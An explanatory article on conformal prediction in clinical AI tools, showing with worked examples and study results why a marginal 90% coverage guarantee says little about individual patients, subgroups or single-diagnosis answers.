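# Over-reliance on statistical coverage guarantees in clinical decision support

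## How a clinical AI tool produces a coverage guarantee

Clinical decision support software gives doctors and nurses information about a particular patient while they decide what to do. Much of the newer software uses a machine learning model that takes in an image, laboratory values or a medical history and produces a probability for each possible diagnosis. Some tools return a prediction set instead of a single answer. This is a list of possible diagnoses, or a range of values where the answer is a number. The set comes with a statement that such sets contain the truth for a stated share of patients, often 90%. Statisticians call that share coverage, and the usual way to secure it is conformal prediction, a family of methods that turns any model's output into prediction sets with a guaranteed average coverage.

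The coverage guarantee is a correct theorem about an average over many patients, but a doctor treats one patient at a time. A doctor who reads "90% coverage" as "I can be 90% sure about this patient" is drawing a conclusion the theorem does not support, and may skip a biopsy because of it. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) warns that blind reliance on the standard argument can foster "an unwarranted sense of safety" and, at worst, contribute to misdiagnosis. The paper focuses on one limitation, the size of the sample behind the guarantee. There are several others, which are easier to see once it is clear where the 90% comes from.

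### From calibration patients to a prediction set

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. The original form retrains the model for every candidate answer, which takes far too much computation for a large neural network. Most applications therefore use split conformal prediction, a 2002 variant that trains the model once. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure, which works as follows in a clinical setting.

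1. The developers split their labelled cases in two. They train a model on one part and then leave the model alone.
2. They run the finished model on the other part, the calibration set. These are patients whose true diagnosis is on record and whom the model has never seen. Each patient gets a nonconformity score, a number for how badly the true diagnosis fits the patient according to the model. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If a patient had melanoma and the model gave melanoma 0.90, the score is 0.10; if the model gave it 0.05, the score is 0.95.
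3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n is the number of calibration patients and α is the share of misses they will tolerate, so that 1 − α is the nominal coverage. The score in that position is the threshold.
4. For a new patient, the tool computes a score for every candidate diagnosis and keeps those at or below the threshold.

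Take 19 calibration patients with skin lesions and α = 0.1. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. Suppose that score is 0.80. Since the score is one minus the probability, a diagnosis enters the set whenever the model gives it at least 0.20. Three new patients might then come out like this (a naevus is an ordinary mole, and the keratosis here is a rough, harmless growth):

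| Patient | Naevus | Melanoma | Keratosis | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | naevus, melanoma |
| B | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | naevus |
| C | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 | naevus, melanoma, keratosis |

The cut-off of 0.20 is the same for all three. The sets differ in size because the model spreads its probability more widely for some patients than for others, which is why users take a large set as a sign of doubt.

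Developers can choose a different score. A popular alternative, adaptive prediction sets, adds up the probabilities from the most likely diagnosis downwards until it reaches the true one, so if patient A had melanoma, the score would be 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.95. When the model predicts a number, the score is often the size of its error, and the threshold becomes a margin on either side of the prediction. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) applies the method to radiotherapy planning, where the model predicts a radiation dose. The theorem holds for any of these scores, but the choice of score determines how large the sets are and, as the next section shows, for which patients they fail.

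### The rank argument

A new patient's true diagnosis is in the set exactly when its score is no higher than the threshold, which is the 18th of the 19 calibration scores. The 90% figure therefore depends on where that diagnosis's score would rank among the 19.

There are now 20 scores in the line. If the new patient is the same sort of case as the calibration patients, nothing makes the new score likelier to be high than low. It has a 1 in 20 chance of being the smallest, a 1 in 20 chance of being the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It lies at or below the 18th calibration score whenever it takes one of the first 18 places, and the chance of that is 18/20, or 90%. (This ignores ties, which can only raise the coverage.)

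The formula adds 1 because the new patient's score is ranked along with the calibration scores. With 20 calibration patients, a developer who took 90% of 20 would again pick the 18th score, but the new patient's score could fall in any of 21 places, so the coverage would be 18/21, about 86%. The formula gives position 19 instead, and 19/21 is 90.5%. Rounding up always leaves a small excess like this. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that without ties the excess is never more than 1/(n + 1).

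With only eight calibration patients, the formula requires a ninth score, which does not exist. By convention, the tool then includes every possible diagnosis. The guarantee still holds because the full list must contain the correct diagnosis, but the doctor learns nothing from it.

This argument does not depend on the model's accuracy. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. The sets are then random selections of labels, just large enough to contain the true label as often as the nominal coverage requires. A poor model produces larger sets but still reaches the nominal coverage. A vendor who reports 90% coverage has therefore given no evidence that the model is good, and a buyer would also have to ask how large the sets are.

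### What the 90% averages over, and what it assumes

In symbols the guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is what the tool knows about a new patient, Y is the true diagnosis and C(X) is the prediction set. The name for this property is marginal coverage, and "marginal" means averaged. The important question is what the probability P ranges over.

The coverage guarantee is an average over new patients, combining easy and hard cases, and common and rare diseases. The theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum level of coverage for particular groups, such as older patients or patients who actually have melanoma. Coverage within such a group is called conditional coverage, a separate property that is harder to guarantee.

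The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn, which is easier to overlook. The 20 places in the line are equally likely only before anyone has looked at the 19 scores. Once the scores are known and the threshold is set at 0.80, the tool's coverage of future patients is a fixed number, which might be 86% or 94%. Kladny and colleagues point out that the theorem in effect describes a clinic that repeatedly recalibrates with new patients, whereas a real clinic calibrates once and then uses the tool for a long time.

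For patient A, then, the theorem does not establish a 90% chance of "naevus or melanoma". Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, state that marginal coverage applies to the distribution of patients and guarantees nothing about a single prediction set. Medical papers nonetheless present it as a guarantee for individual patients. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a skin-lesion study, correctly describes the guarantee as marginal, but in the next sentence offers "for each individual" an uncertainty bound useful for personalised medicine. The tool does return a separate set for each individual, but the 90% does not apply to that set. Even specialists write this way. Lu, Angelopoulos and Pomerantz (2022), in *Improving Trustworthiness of AI Disease Severity Rating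 in Medical Imaging*, introduce their method as giving clinicians assurances about overall performance "and most importantly for a given study", where a study is one patient's scan. Their methods section then correctly defines marginal coverage as holding only on average. One of the three also co-authored the textbook, so ignorance of the theorem can hardly explain the wording, which gives a clinical audience the interpretation it wants to hear.

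The main assumption is that calibration patients and new patients are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. This holds by construction if a hospital randomly splits last year's biopsies into a calibration set and a test set. Exchangeability is slightly weaker than the standard assumption that cases are independent draws from one distribution, because exchangeable cases may depend on each other.

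Exchangeable patients must still all follow the same distribution, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note. It is therefore odd that *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) says exchangeability "permits certain forms of distributional shift". The calibration patients and the new patients may both differ from those on whom the developers trained the model, but the assumption rules out a difference in distribution between the two groups. A hospital that calibrates the tool this year and uses it next year is relying on no such difference arising.

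The second condition, which developers can break without noticing, is that they must settle on the model and the score before they look at the calibration results. In an exercise set by Angelopoulos and colleagues, a developer has two finished models, checks which makes smaller errors on the calibration patients, and then uses those same patients to set the threshold for the better one. Because that model was chosen partly for how well it suited those particular patients, a new patient's score is no longer interchangeable with theirs, and the guarantee of 1 − α no longer holds.

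### Coverage, calibrated probability and confidence interval

Coverage is easy to confuse with two other figures that clinical papers report. One is the calibrated probability. If a model's risk estimates are calibrated, 70% of the patients to whom it gives a 70% risk of a disease turn out to have it. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* writes this as P(Y = 1 | S = r) = r, where S is the patient's risk score and Y = 1 means the patient has the disease.

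Calibration is assessed separately for each group of patients who received the same predicted probability, while marginal coverage is a single average over all patients. The model gave patient A a probability of 0.70 for naevus and 0.25 for melanoma. If those probabilities are trustworthy, the chance that A has one or the other is 95%. Otherwise the chance is unknown, and conformal prediction does not fix this, because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and only sets the threshold for including a diagnosis in the prediction set.

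Clinical statisticians distinguish four levels of calibration. The least demanding, according to *Calibration*, an article on predictive algorithms in medicine, compares the average predicted risk with the overall rate of the event. Marginal coverage is about as demanding, because it also checks one average against one target. Neither property makes a tool informative, since a model that gives every patient the overall frequency of the disease is perfectly calibrated, and a tool that lists every diagnosis has perfect coverage.

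The vocabulary adds to the confusion. The "calibration set" in conformal prediction is not used to calibrate probabilities, and Mehrtens and colleagues, who are otherwise careful, write "provable calibration guarantees" when they mean coverage. A clinician who has learned to ask whether a risk score is calibrated could easily take such a phrase to mean that it is.

The other figure is the confidence interval around a measure of performance. *External validation and logistic recalibration of POSSUM and P-POSSUM* examines scores that predict complications after liver surgery. It reports a calibration slope of 0.837 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.802 to 0.908. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower one suggests that the predicted risks are too extreme. The interval shows how precisely the researchers know the slope, but not what will happen to any one patient. With more patients, it would shrink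 towards a point. A prediction set does not shrink in this way. With a million calibration patients, the threshold would settle at a fixed value, but patient A's lesion would look as ambiguous as before and the set could well still hold two diagnoses.

Measured coverage has its own confidence interval. If a hospital checks 200 patients and finds the true diagnosis in 180 of the sets, the empirical coverage is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 94%. Medical researchers confuse the terms here too. In the abstract of their spine paper, Lu and colleagues wrongly call the user's chosen probability a "confidence interval".

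### Why medicine took it up

According to Kladny and colleagues, doctors can use a measure of uncertainty to choose between immediate action, further tests and watchful waiting, to discuss a decision with the patient, and to pick out cases for a second look. Many earlier methods of estimating uncertainty needed access to the inside of the model or special training, and came without guarantees. Conformal prediction needs only the model's output and some labelled patients, which makes it useful to hospitals because they buy much of their software as sealed products. In *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021), Lu, Lemay and colleagues argued that manufacturers of regulated devices would not let customers alter or even inspect their models, and that conformal prediction avoids this problem. *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware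 risk stratification*, a 2026 study of coronary artery disease that uses the one-minus-probability score from the example above, cites the same advantage.

The second attraction is that a prediction set resembles a differential diagnosis, the list a physician draws up of conditions that could explain an unclear case. Lu and colleagues illustrated this with a skin lesion. An ordinary classifier would report "basal cell carcinoma, 0.51", while the conformal version might return basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma and seborrhoeic keratosis, which is much closer to how a dermatologist would put it. They also interviewed four clinicians from one hospital system. One, a radiologist, asked developers not to "overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%" and wanted a plain verdict such as "highly confident" or "cautionary". This supports the case against bare probabilities more than the case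 for sets, since a verdict on reliability is not a list of diagnoses.

*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* tested how closely conformal sets resemble a differential diagnosis, using images of cervical cells that several experts had each labelled. If the resemblance holds, the sets should roughly match the labels that the experts considered possible. Across three conformal methods and three models, the sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely classes as well, as we would expect from the rank argument. A physician adds a condition to the list because of something about the patient, whereas a conformal set includes every class whose score falls below a threshold chosen to maintain average coverage.

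Early results were still encouraging. In 2022, for example, Lu and colleagues tested a model that grades spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, on a four-point scale from none to severe. They had MRI scans from 409 patients, with 6,093 gradings in all. They calibrated on a random 5% of the patients, tested on the rest and repeated this 100 times. With a coverage target of 90%, their preferred method reached 90.1% with an average of 1.28 grades per set. A rival method reached 90.0%, but its sets contained an average of 3.44 of the four possible grades and so gave almost no information about severity.

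Large sets were a useful warning of problem scans. Among the 70 cases with the greatest uncertainty, a neuroradiologist found 17 with significant anomalies: 11 with artefacts from metal implants, four blurred by movement, one with a large tumour and one with a severe congenital abnormality. A random sample of 70 contained only five, all with metal artefacts.

The test conditions were favourable, though. Calibration and test patients were drawn at random from the same pool, so the two groups could differ only by chance. The theorem did not strictly apply to the individual gradings, because each patient contributed many of them and gradings from the same spine resemble each other more than gradings from different spines. The "true" grades came from an automatic keyword search of radiologists' reports, so the 90% coverage was measured against the wording of the reports. The paper calls for prospective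 evaluation in more realistic settings.

Interest in conformal prediction has since spread well beyond imaging, although the 2026 fatty-liver paper still describes its use in risk models built on ordinary patient records as limited. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* presents a lung cancer prototype that treats a prediction set containing both outcomes as a sign that the measured biomarkers are not enough to predict the response, and that the patient needs closer monitoring or more tests. This use is sensible and depends little on the 90% guarantee.

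*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) tested models on four cancer classification tasks and reports that the prediction set contained the correct label in 79.7% of the cases the model got wrong. In one breast cancer case, the model gave 0.336 to "indeterminate" and 0.331 to the true subtype, triple negative, and the set included both, along with a third label. The set was clearly useful in that case, but the 79.7% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a high "rescue rate" follows largely from the coverage level. Suppose a model is right half the time, and its sets always include its first choice and reach 90% coverage. Out of 100 patients, the sets miss the correct label for 10, all of them among the 50 the model got wrong. The sets therefore contain the correct label for the other 40 of those 50, or 80%, even if their additional labels were included by chance.

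## Why 90% coverage overall can mean much less for some patients

A tool with 90% coverage misses the true diagnosis for one patient in ten, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that those misses are spread evenly across patients. They may fall mostly on older people, people with dark skin or people with melanoma, as long as coverage among other patients is high enough to keep the overall rate at 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25.

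### Coverage for a patient, a group and a diagnosis

Three versions of conditional coverage matter in a clinic:

- For an individual: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x. Among patients with exactly these features, at least 90% of the sets contain the truth.
- For a group: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α, where G might be women over 80.
- For a diagnosis: P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α. Among patients who really have melanoma, at least 90% of the sets include melanoma.

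Coverage for a particular diagnosis resembles sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom a test detects. A doctor who wants to know how often the tool would leave melanoma off the list for a patient who has it needs the coverage for melanoma, which can't be determined from marginal coverage.

Mehrtens and colleagues show how coverage can differ between groups, using an invented dermatology clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. The tool covers 92% of the white patients and 62% of the black patients. Overall coverage is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.62 = 0.905, so the tool passes a check of its 90% claim. Out of 1,000 patients, it misses 76 of the 950 white patients and 19 of the 50 black patients.

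The gap could be much larger. If the tool misses 10% of all patients, those misses could all fall in one group. Coverage could then be as low as 80% for a group that makes up half of the patients, 60% for a group that makes up a quarter, and zero for a group that makes up a tenth or less. In the skin photographs that Lu and colleagues used to study fair conformal predictors, the 11 malignant conditions together account for 13.7% of cases. A tool could cover only 27% of the malignant cases and still reach 90% coverage overall.

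### The skin-lesion experiment

Mehrtens and colleagues also ran tests on real images from HAM10K, a collection of skin-lesion images in seven diagnostic classes. They trained five neural networks of the same design, which reached an average accuracy of 77.8%. For each network, they drew 500 calibration images at random from a pool of 967 and repeated the draw ten times. They used adaptive prediction sets and averaged the results over all networks and draws.

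Overall coverage was close to the target, but it was above the target for naevi, which are common, harmless moles, and below it for each of the other six classes, including melanoma. This error is in the wrong direction for a clinic, because the surplus coverage went to the harmless class. Mehrtens and colleagues plot these results as curves without stating percentages, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

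A single threshold for all diagnoses produces this pattern whenever the common diagnosis is also the easier one to identify. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients have a naevus, 200 have melanoma, and the threshold is 0.80, as in the earlier example. If 96% of the naevi and 66% of the melanomas score at or below 0.80, overall coverage is 90%. A higher threshold would cover more melanomas, but the procedure sets the threshold from the pooled scores alone, and 0.80 already covers 90% of those.

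The choice of score affects which patients get less coverage. When a model predicts a number and the score is the absolute error, every patient gets the same margin, which is too wide for patients whose outcomes are easy to predict and too narrow for those whose outcomes vary a lot. Adaptive prediction sets adjust to the individual patient, but they did not equalise coverage between diagnoses on HAM10K.

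Mehrtens and colleagues also sorted the same sets by size. Coverage varied considerably with set size, and sets with one diagnosis had coverage above the target, which the method does not guarantee. Since overall coverage was close to the target, the larger sets must, on average, have contained the correct diagnosis less often than the target rate, even though a doctor may well regard a list of three diagnoses as the cautious output.

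### Subgroup measurements from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent measurement concerns Alzheimer's disease. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast brain and cognitive markers one, two and four years after a first visit. The models output a band of values for each marker, and a visit counts as covered only if every audited marker lies inside its band. The researchers used data from two research cohorts, ADNI (400 people) and OASIS-3 (658). For nearly every attribute, such as age or genetic risk, they named the highest-risk group before looking at its coverage.

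A single band for the whole population gave coverage that was, on average, 6.1 percentage points too low in groups defined by genetic risk or disease severity (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). Across demographic groups (sex, age, education and race), the average shortfall was zero, but only because excess coverage in some groups offset shortfalls in others. Coverage was about 5 points too low for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points too low for people with little education.

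The abstract states that population-level bands under-covered high-risk groups in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target. The body of the paper attributes the 57 to "a standard recipe" and reports elsewhere that the population band fell short in 44% of high-risk groups, which would be about 30 of 68. The larger number seems to count a failure of either of two standard methods, the population band or a separate band for each group. The 6.1-point average is more reliable than this count or single results. Among ADNI patients with the most severe dementia ratings, for example, the population band covered 33 of 40 visits (82.5%) against a target of 90%, and chance alone could account for the difference.

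Another study of brain markers, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025), found that population bands under-covered Black and Asian participants, patients with mild cognitive impairment, and people with two copies of APOE4, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. In Zhong and colleagues' ADNI data, by contrast, the population band covered 95% of visits by non-white participants, above the 90% target. Which groups are under-covered evidently depends on the model, the markers and the cohort, so a hospital cannot infer it from an audit done elsewhere.

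Coverage within a diagnosis can be further from the target. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, tested several methods on BACH, a set of breast tissue images in four classes from normal to invasive cancer. Standard conformal prediction reached 89.2% coverage overall, but coverage in the individual classes differed from the 90% target by an average of 15.7 percentage points. That average includes coverage above the target as well as below it, and overall coverage varied a good deal between the 20 runs, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

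### Why no method can guarantee 90% for every individual

No useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for each patient without assumptions about how patients and diseases are distributed. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves this by contradiction.

Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for every individual in every possible population, but leaves melanoma off the list more than 10% of the time for patients with a particular set of features. A second population could be identical to the first except that everyone with almost exactly those features has melanoma. If the range of features is narrow enough, a calibration set will almost never include anyone from this group, so the calibration data will look the same in both populations. The method will therefore produce the same lists and still omit melanoma more than 10% of the time for these patients.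 In the second population they all have melanoma, so every omission is a miss and their coverage is below 90%, which contradicts the guarantee.

The same argument applies to every other diagnosis, so each one must appear in the set at least 90% of the time for practically every patient. With seven diagnoses, the sets must contain at least 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 of them on average. When the answer is a number, the range must be infinitely wide at least 90% of the time. Vovk notes that a trivial method reaches the limit by returning the full list 90% of the time and an empty one otherwise, without using any information about the patient.

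The result does not apply to patients whose exact features recur. If the tool used only sex and age band, many calibration patients would match each new patient, and the tool could attain coverage for that combination. But practically no two patients have the same image or panel of laboratory values.

It is reasonable to assume that patients who look alike tend to have similar diseases, so a clinician might object that the second population is absurd. Barber and colleagues cite methods that use assumptions of this kind to approach individual coverage as the amount of data grows. But a developer who relies on one gives up the main advantage of conformal prediction, a guarantee that holds whatever the distribution. The theorem rules out guaranteeing individual coverage for every distribution, but a particular tool may still perform well for a particular patient.

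Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could meet a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. Running the standard method at 99.5% coverage is a crude way to meet it. Even if the 0.5% of patients who are missed all belong to one subgroup of 10%, that subgroup has a miss rate of 5%. The prediction sets are much larger, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better. The requirement is hard to meet because "every subgroup" includes arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing medically in common. Useful guarantees become possible again once the developer names a limited family of groups in advance.

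### A separate threshold for each group or diagnosis

The simplest fix is to calibrate each group separately, a method known as Mondrian conformal prediction. The developers sort the calibration patients into non-overlapping groups, compute a threshold for each group, and apply each group's threshold to new patients in that group. The rank argument then holds within every group, so the 90% coverage guarantee does too.

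The version for diagnoses works differently because the new patient's diagnosis isn't known yet, so the tool compares each candidate diagnosis only with calibration patients who had it. In the earlier example, patient B's set was "naevus", and the model gave melanoma 0.05. Suppose the threshold among melanoma patients in the calibration set is 0.95. Melanoma now enters any set where the model gives it at least 0.05, so B's set becomes "naevus, melanoma". The method achieves its coverage of melanoma by adding it to the sets of many people who have a mole.

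Vovk tested this version on a collection of emails, with a target error of 5%. The standard method had an error rate of 3.6% on genuine emails and 9.1% on spam. Using a separate threshold for each class brought the rates to 5.1% and 5.2%. This approach works when both classes have many examples, as they did among his 999 calibration messages.

In medicine the rare classes tend to be the important ones. A 90% threshold needs at least nine calibration cases, so a rare disease with only eight would appear on every patient's list, and patients from a demographic group with only eight would receive lists of every possible diagnosis. But Vovk advises against letting a typical category fall much below 100 cases. For a disease that accounts for 1% of cases, collecting 100 examples means keeping about 10,000 labelled patients out of training. Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether a developer with that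 much data should use it to set thresholds or to train a better model.

Some developers avoid the useless output by taking the largest score they have as the threshold. This abandons the guarantee. With n calibration cases in a group, coverage is then n/(n + 1), so five cases give 83%, whatever the nominal figure. Zhong and colleagues used this rule in their Alzheimer's audit, and the results for one of their two models on the ADNI cohort, at a target of 90%, show what it does to small groups:

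| Group | Test visits | One band for everyone | Separate band per group | Combined repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 277 | 90.6% | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| Non-white participants | 81 | 95.1% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease | 55 | 89.1% | 70.9% | 90.9% |
| Two copies of APOE4 | 45 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% |
| Most severe dementia rating | 40 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% |

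Using separate bands for each group improved coverage for people aged 80 or over but reduced it for all the smaller groups. For people with two copies of APOE4, coverage fell from slightly below target to far below it.

The combined repair keeps the separate bands but enlarges the calibration data. The researchers divided the patients into ten parts and scored each part with a model that had not trained on it, so that patients from the other nine parts could all serve for calibration. This raised the typical number of calibration visits for each group and forecast date from about 17 to about 78. They also kept each group's band at least as wide as the population band. Coverage reached the target in 91% of the high-risk groups. The bands for patients with the most severe dementia ratings became 2.1 times as wide as the reference band because these patients are hard to forecast. However, reusing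 the data this way lowers the formal guarantee for overall coverage to only about 80% at a nominal 90%, so the good figures in the last column are measurements that a new hospital would have to repeat.

Calibrating separately for each group usually produces larger sets, even when data are less scarce. Lu and colleagues calibrated by skin type on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 photographs showing 114 skin conditions, labelled on a six-point scale of skin tone. At a target of 90%, their measure of the difference in coverage between skin types fell only from 0.026 to 0.024, while the same measure for set size rose from 3.5 to 9.7. The darkest skin type, about 4% of the photographs, and the lightest both received larger sets. Lu and colleagues think these sets better describe the uncertainty in each group, and call the approach promising. Their figures at the 90% level only weakly support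 that, because coverage was already nearly equal and separate calibration mostly made set sizes more unequal. It reduced the difference in coverage somewhat more at lower coverage levels, such as from 0.059 to 0.045 at 50%.

On the breast tissue images, the most thorough form of separate calibration produced sets containing an average of 3.87 of the four possible labels. Zhong and colleagues propose an alternative that learns which patients have similar patterns of error and lets them share calibration data, without requiring their race or sex. It reduced the average gap between class coverage and the target from 15.7 to 6.2 points, with an average of 2.22 labels per set. Its guarantee still applies only to average coverage across all patients. The improvement within classes depends on how well the system has learned the error patterns, so a hospital would still have to measure it.

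### Overlapping groups

Mondrian calibration assigns each patient to one group, but an 82-year-old woman with dark skin belongs to several. Splitting patients by every combination of traits solves this in principle, but soon leaves too few patients in each group. Two sexes, five age bands and six skin types already make 60 groups, so 100 cases per group would require 6,000 calibration patients, even if they were evenly spread.

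Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a way to handle overlap. They start from the fact that coverage for every individual is equivalent to the equation

E[f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0

holding for every function f of the patient's features. The term 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 when the set contains the truth and 0 when it does not, so the bracket records how far coverage departs from the target, and f determines how much each patient counts. If f is 1 for everyone, the equation describes ordinary marginal coverage. If f is 1 for women over 80 and 0 for everyone else, it describes coverage in that group. Demanding the equation for all functions is impossible, as Vovk showed, but a developer can demand it for a chosen list of them.

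For groups, the method replaces the single threshold with a sum of adjustments, one for each group the patient belongs to. The 82-year-old's threshold combines adjustments for women, for her age and for her skin type, and each adjustment uses data from all the calibration patients in that group. The functions can also describe changes in the mix of patients, such as an increase in elderly patients at a clinic, and coverage then holds under each of the listed changes.

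The guarantee has a price that depends on the size of the group. Coverage in a group G lies between 1 − α and

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) · P(G)),

where P(G) is the group's share of patients. With ten groups, 999 calibration patients and a group that makes up 5% of them, the last term is 10/(1,000 × 0.05) = 0.2. The upper limit is then above 100%, so the theorem allows sets so large that they never miss. With 9,999 calibration patients the term falls to 0.02, and coverage must lie between 90% and 92%. A randomised version gives exactly 90% at any sample size, but chance then plays a part in which diagnoses a patient's list contains.

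In the Alzheimer's audit, this method restored coverage about as well as the combined repair. For one of the two models, at a target of 95%, it covered 95.7% of visits in the high-risk clinical groups, but its bands were 1.68 times the reference width, compared with 1.42 times for the combined repair. Neither method can make up for having too few patients. For people who carried APOE4 and also had the most severe dementia ratings, coverage at a target of 90% was 64% with one band for everyone and 73% with a band for all APOE4 carriers. Only about 12 calibration visits came from this group. At a target of 95%, their coverage stayed near 91% even with the combined repair.

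However a developer draws the groups, coverage within each one is still an average. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that men and women can have equal coverage overall while large differences remain within particular occupations. Average list lengths can mislead in the same way. Women might receive shorter lists than men on average because more of them have easily recognised conditions, even if their lists are longer for each individual condition. The paper's method adjusts the scores to shrink the finer differences while keeping the guarantee for the larger groups. The paper also derives a limit on how far any method can shrink these differences while keeping coverage equal between the larger groups.

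### When equal coverage does not give equal help

All these repairs are meant to equalise coverage. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether equal coverage also makes people's decisions more equal. They recruited 600 members of the public to identify occupations from photographs, occupations from short biographies, or emotions from recorded speech. Some participants worked without help, and others saw prediction sets with a 90% coverage target, calibrated either for everyone together or separately by group.

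In the photograph task, calibrating separately by age group cut the largest difference in coverage between groups from 11.4 to 2.6 points, but raised the largest difference in average set size from 0.75 to 3.16 labels. With ordinary sets, the odds of a correct answer were 34% higher than without help for photographs of younger people and 8% higher for photographs of older people. With equalised coverage, the odds were 37% higher for younger people's photographs and 9% lower for older people's. The benefit was more unequal with equalised coverage in all three tasks, probably because only small sets help people choose, and the harder group needs larger sets to reach 90% coverage.

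Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for equal set sizes instead, but that advice does not transfer easily to a clinic. Several of their results for single groups were not statistically significant, the participants were not clinicians, and leaving the right occupation off a list harms nobody. Equal set sizes would also usually lower coverage for the group that is harder to diagnose, which is the failure that separate thresholds are supposed to prevent for melanoma. The experiment better supports publishing set size next to coverage for every group.

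## Why coverage does not give the accuracy of single-diagnosis answers

A tool with 90% marginal coverage may be right less than 90% of the time when it gives a single diagnosis. Marginal coverage is an average over all patients, and it does not guarantee the same rate within a subgroup, such as patients whose prediction sets contain one diagnosis. A doctor who knows the 90% figure may well assume that it applies to these patients. This mistake matters because a single diagnosis looks like a firm answer and is the easiest to act on, whereas a list of three usually leads to more tests.

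Suppose a tool examines biopsies from 1,000 patients and labels each one "cancer", "benign" or both. For 600 patients it returns both labels. One of the two must be right, so these patients automatically count as covered. The other 400 get a single label, which is wrong for 100 of them. Its answers include the correct label for 600 + 300 = 900 patients, so coverage is 90%, but the error rate among single-label answers is 100 out of 400, or 25%.

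### Where the misses go

The same arithmetic works for any two-class task. A set with both labels is never wrong, and an empty set, which contains no label at all, always is. Every other miss must therefore be a one-label set with the wrong label. From this, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive a formula for tools whose overall miss rate is exactly α:

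error rate of one-label sets = (α − share of empty sets) / (share of one-label sets)

In the example this is (0.10 − 0) / 0.40 = 0.25. The fewer definite answers a tool gives at a fixed coverage, the worse they are. With 90% coverage and no empty sets, the possibilities include these:

| Patients with one label | Patients with both labels | Error rate of one-label answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 11% |
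| 40% | 60% | 25% |
| 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 100% |

Mehrtens and colleagues use the first and last rows to show how much a tool's value can vary at the same coverage. The last row is absurd in practice, because the model would have to be wrong in exactly the cases where it was most confident, but the coverage guarantee does not rule it out.

A hospital can use the formula without knowing any patient's true diagnosis, because it only needs to count the sets of each size. If a tool with 90% nominal coverage gives 700 of 1,000 patients a single label and produces no empty sets, about 100 of those 700 answers (14%) should be wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest plotting this estimate for many values of α before choosing one.

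The estimate is correct only if the real coverage is 90%, and a small difference in coverage produces a larger error in the estimate. If coverage in the biopsy example were 88%, the 400 definite answers would contain 120 errors, an error rate of 30% instead of 25%. According to Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, earlier papers used several conflicting formulas, and even the nearly correct ones did not account for the fact that a tool calibrated once does not have exactly its nominal coverage.

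The problem is especially serious in two-class tasks, because a set containing both labels rules nothing out, whereas a set of two out of seven skin conditions still rules out five. Doctors will naturally ignore the two-label sets and use the rest, which contain all the errors.

Many medical questions have two possible answers, and some tools with more classes in effect address such a question. Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven HAM10K diagnoses into benign and malignant, the distinction that matters most for treatment, and found that most of the prediction sets contained both kinds. Raising the coverage target makes sets with only one label even rarer.

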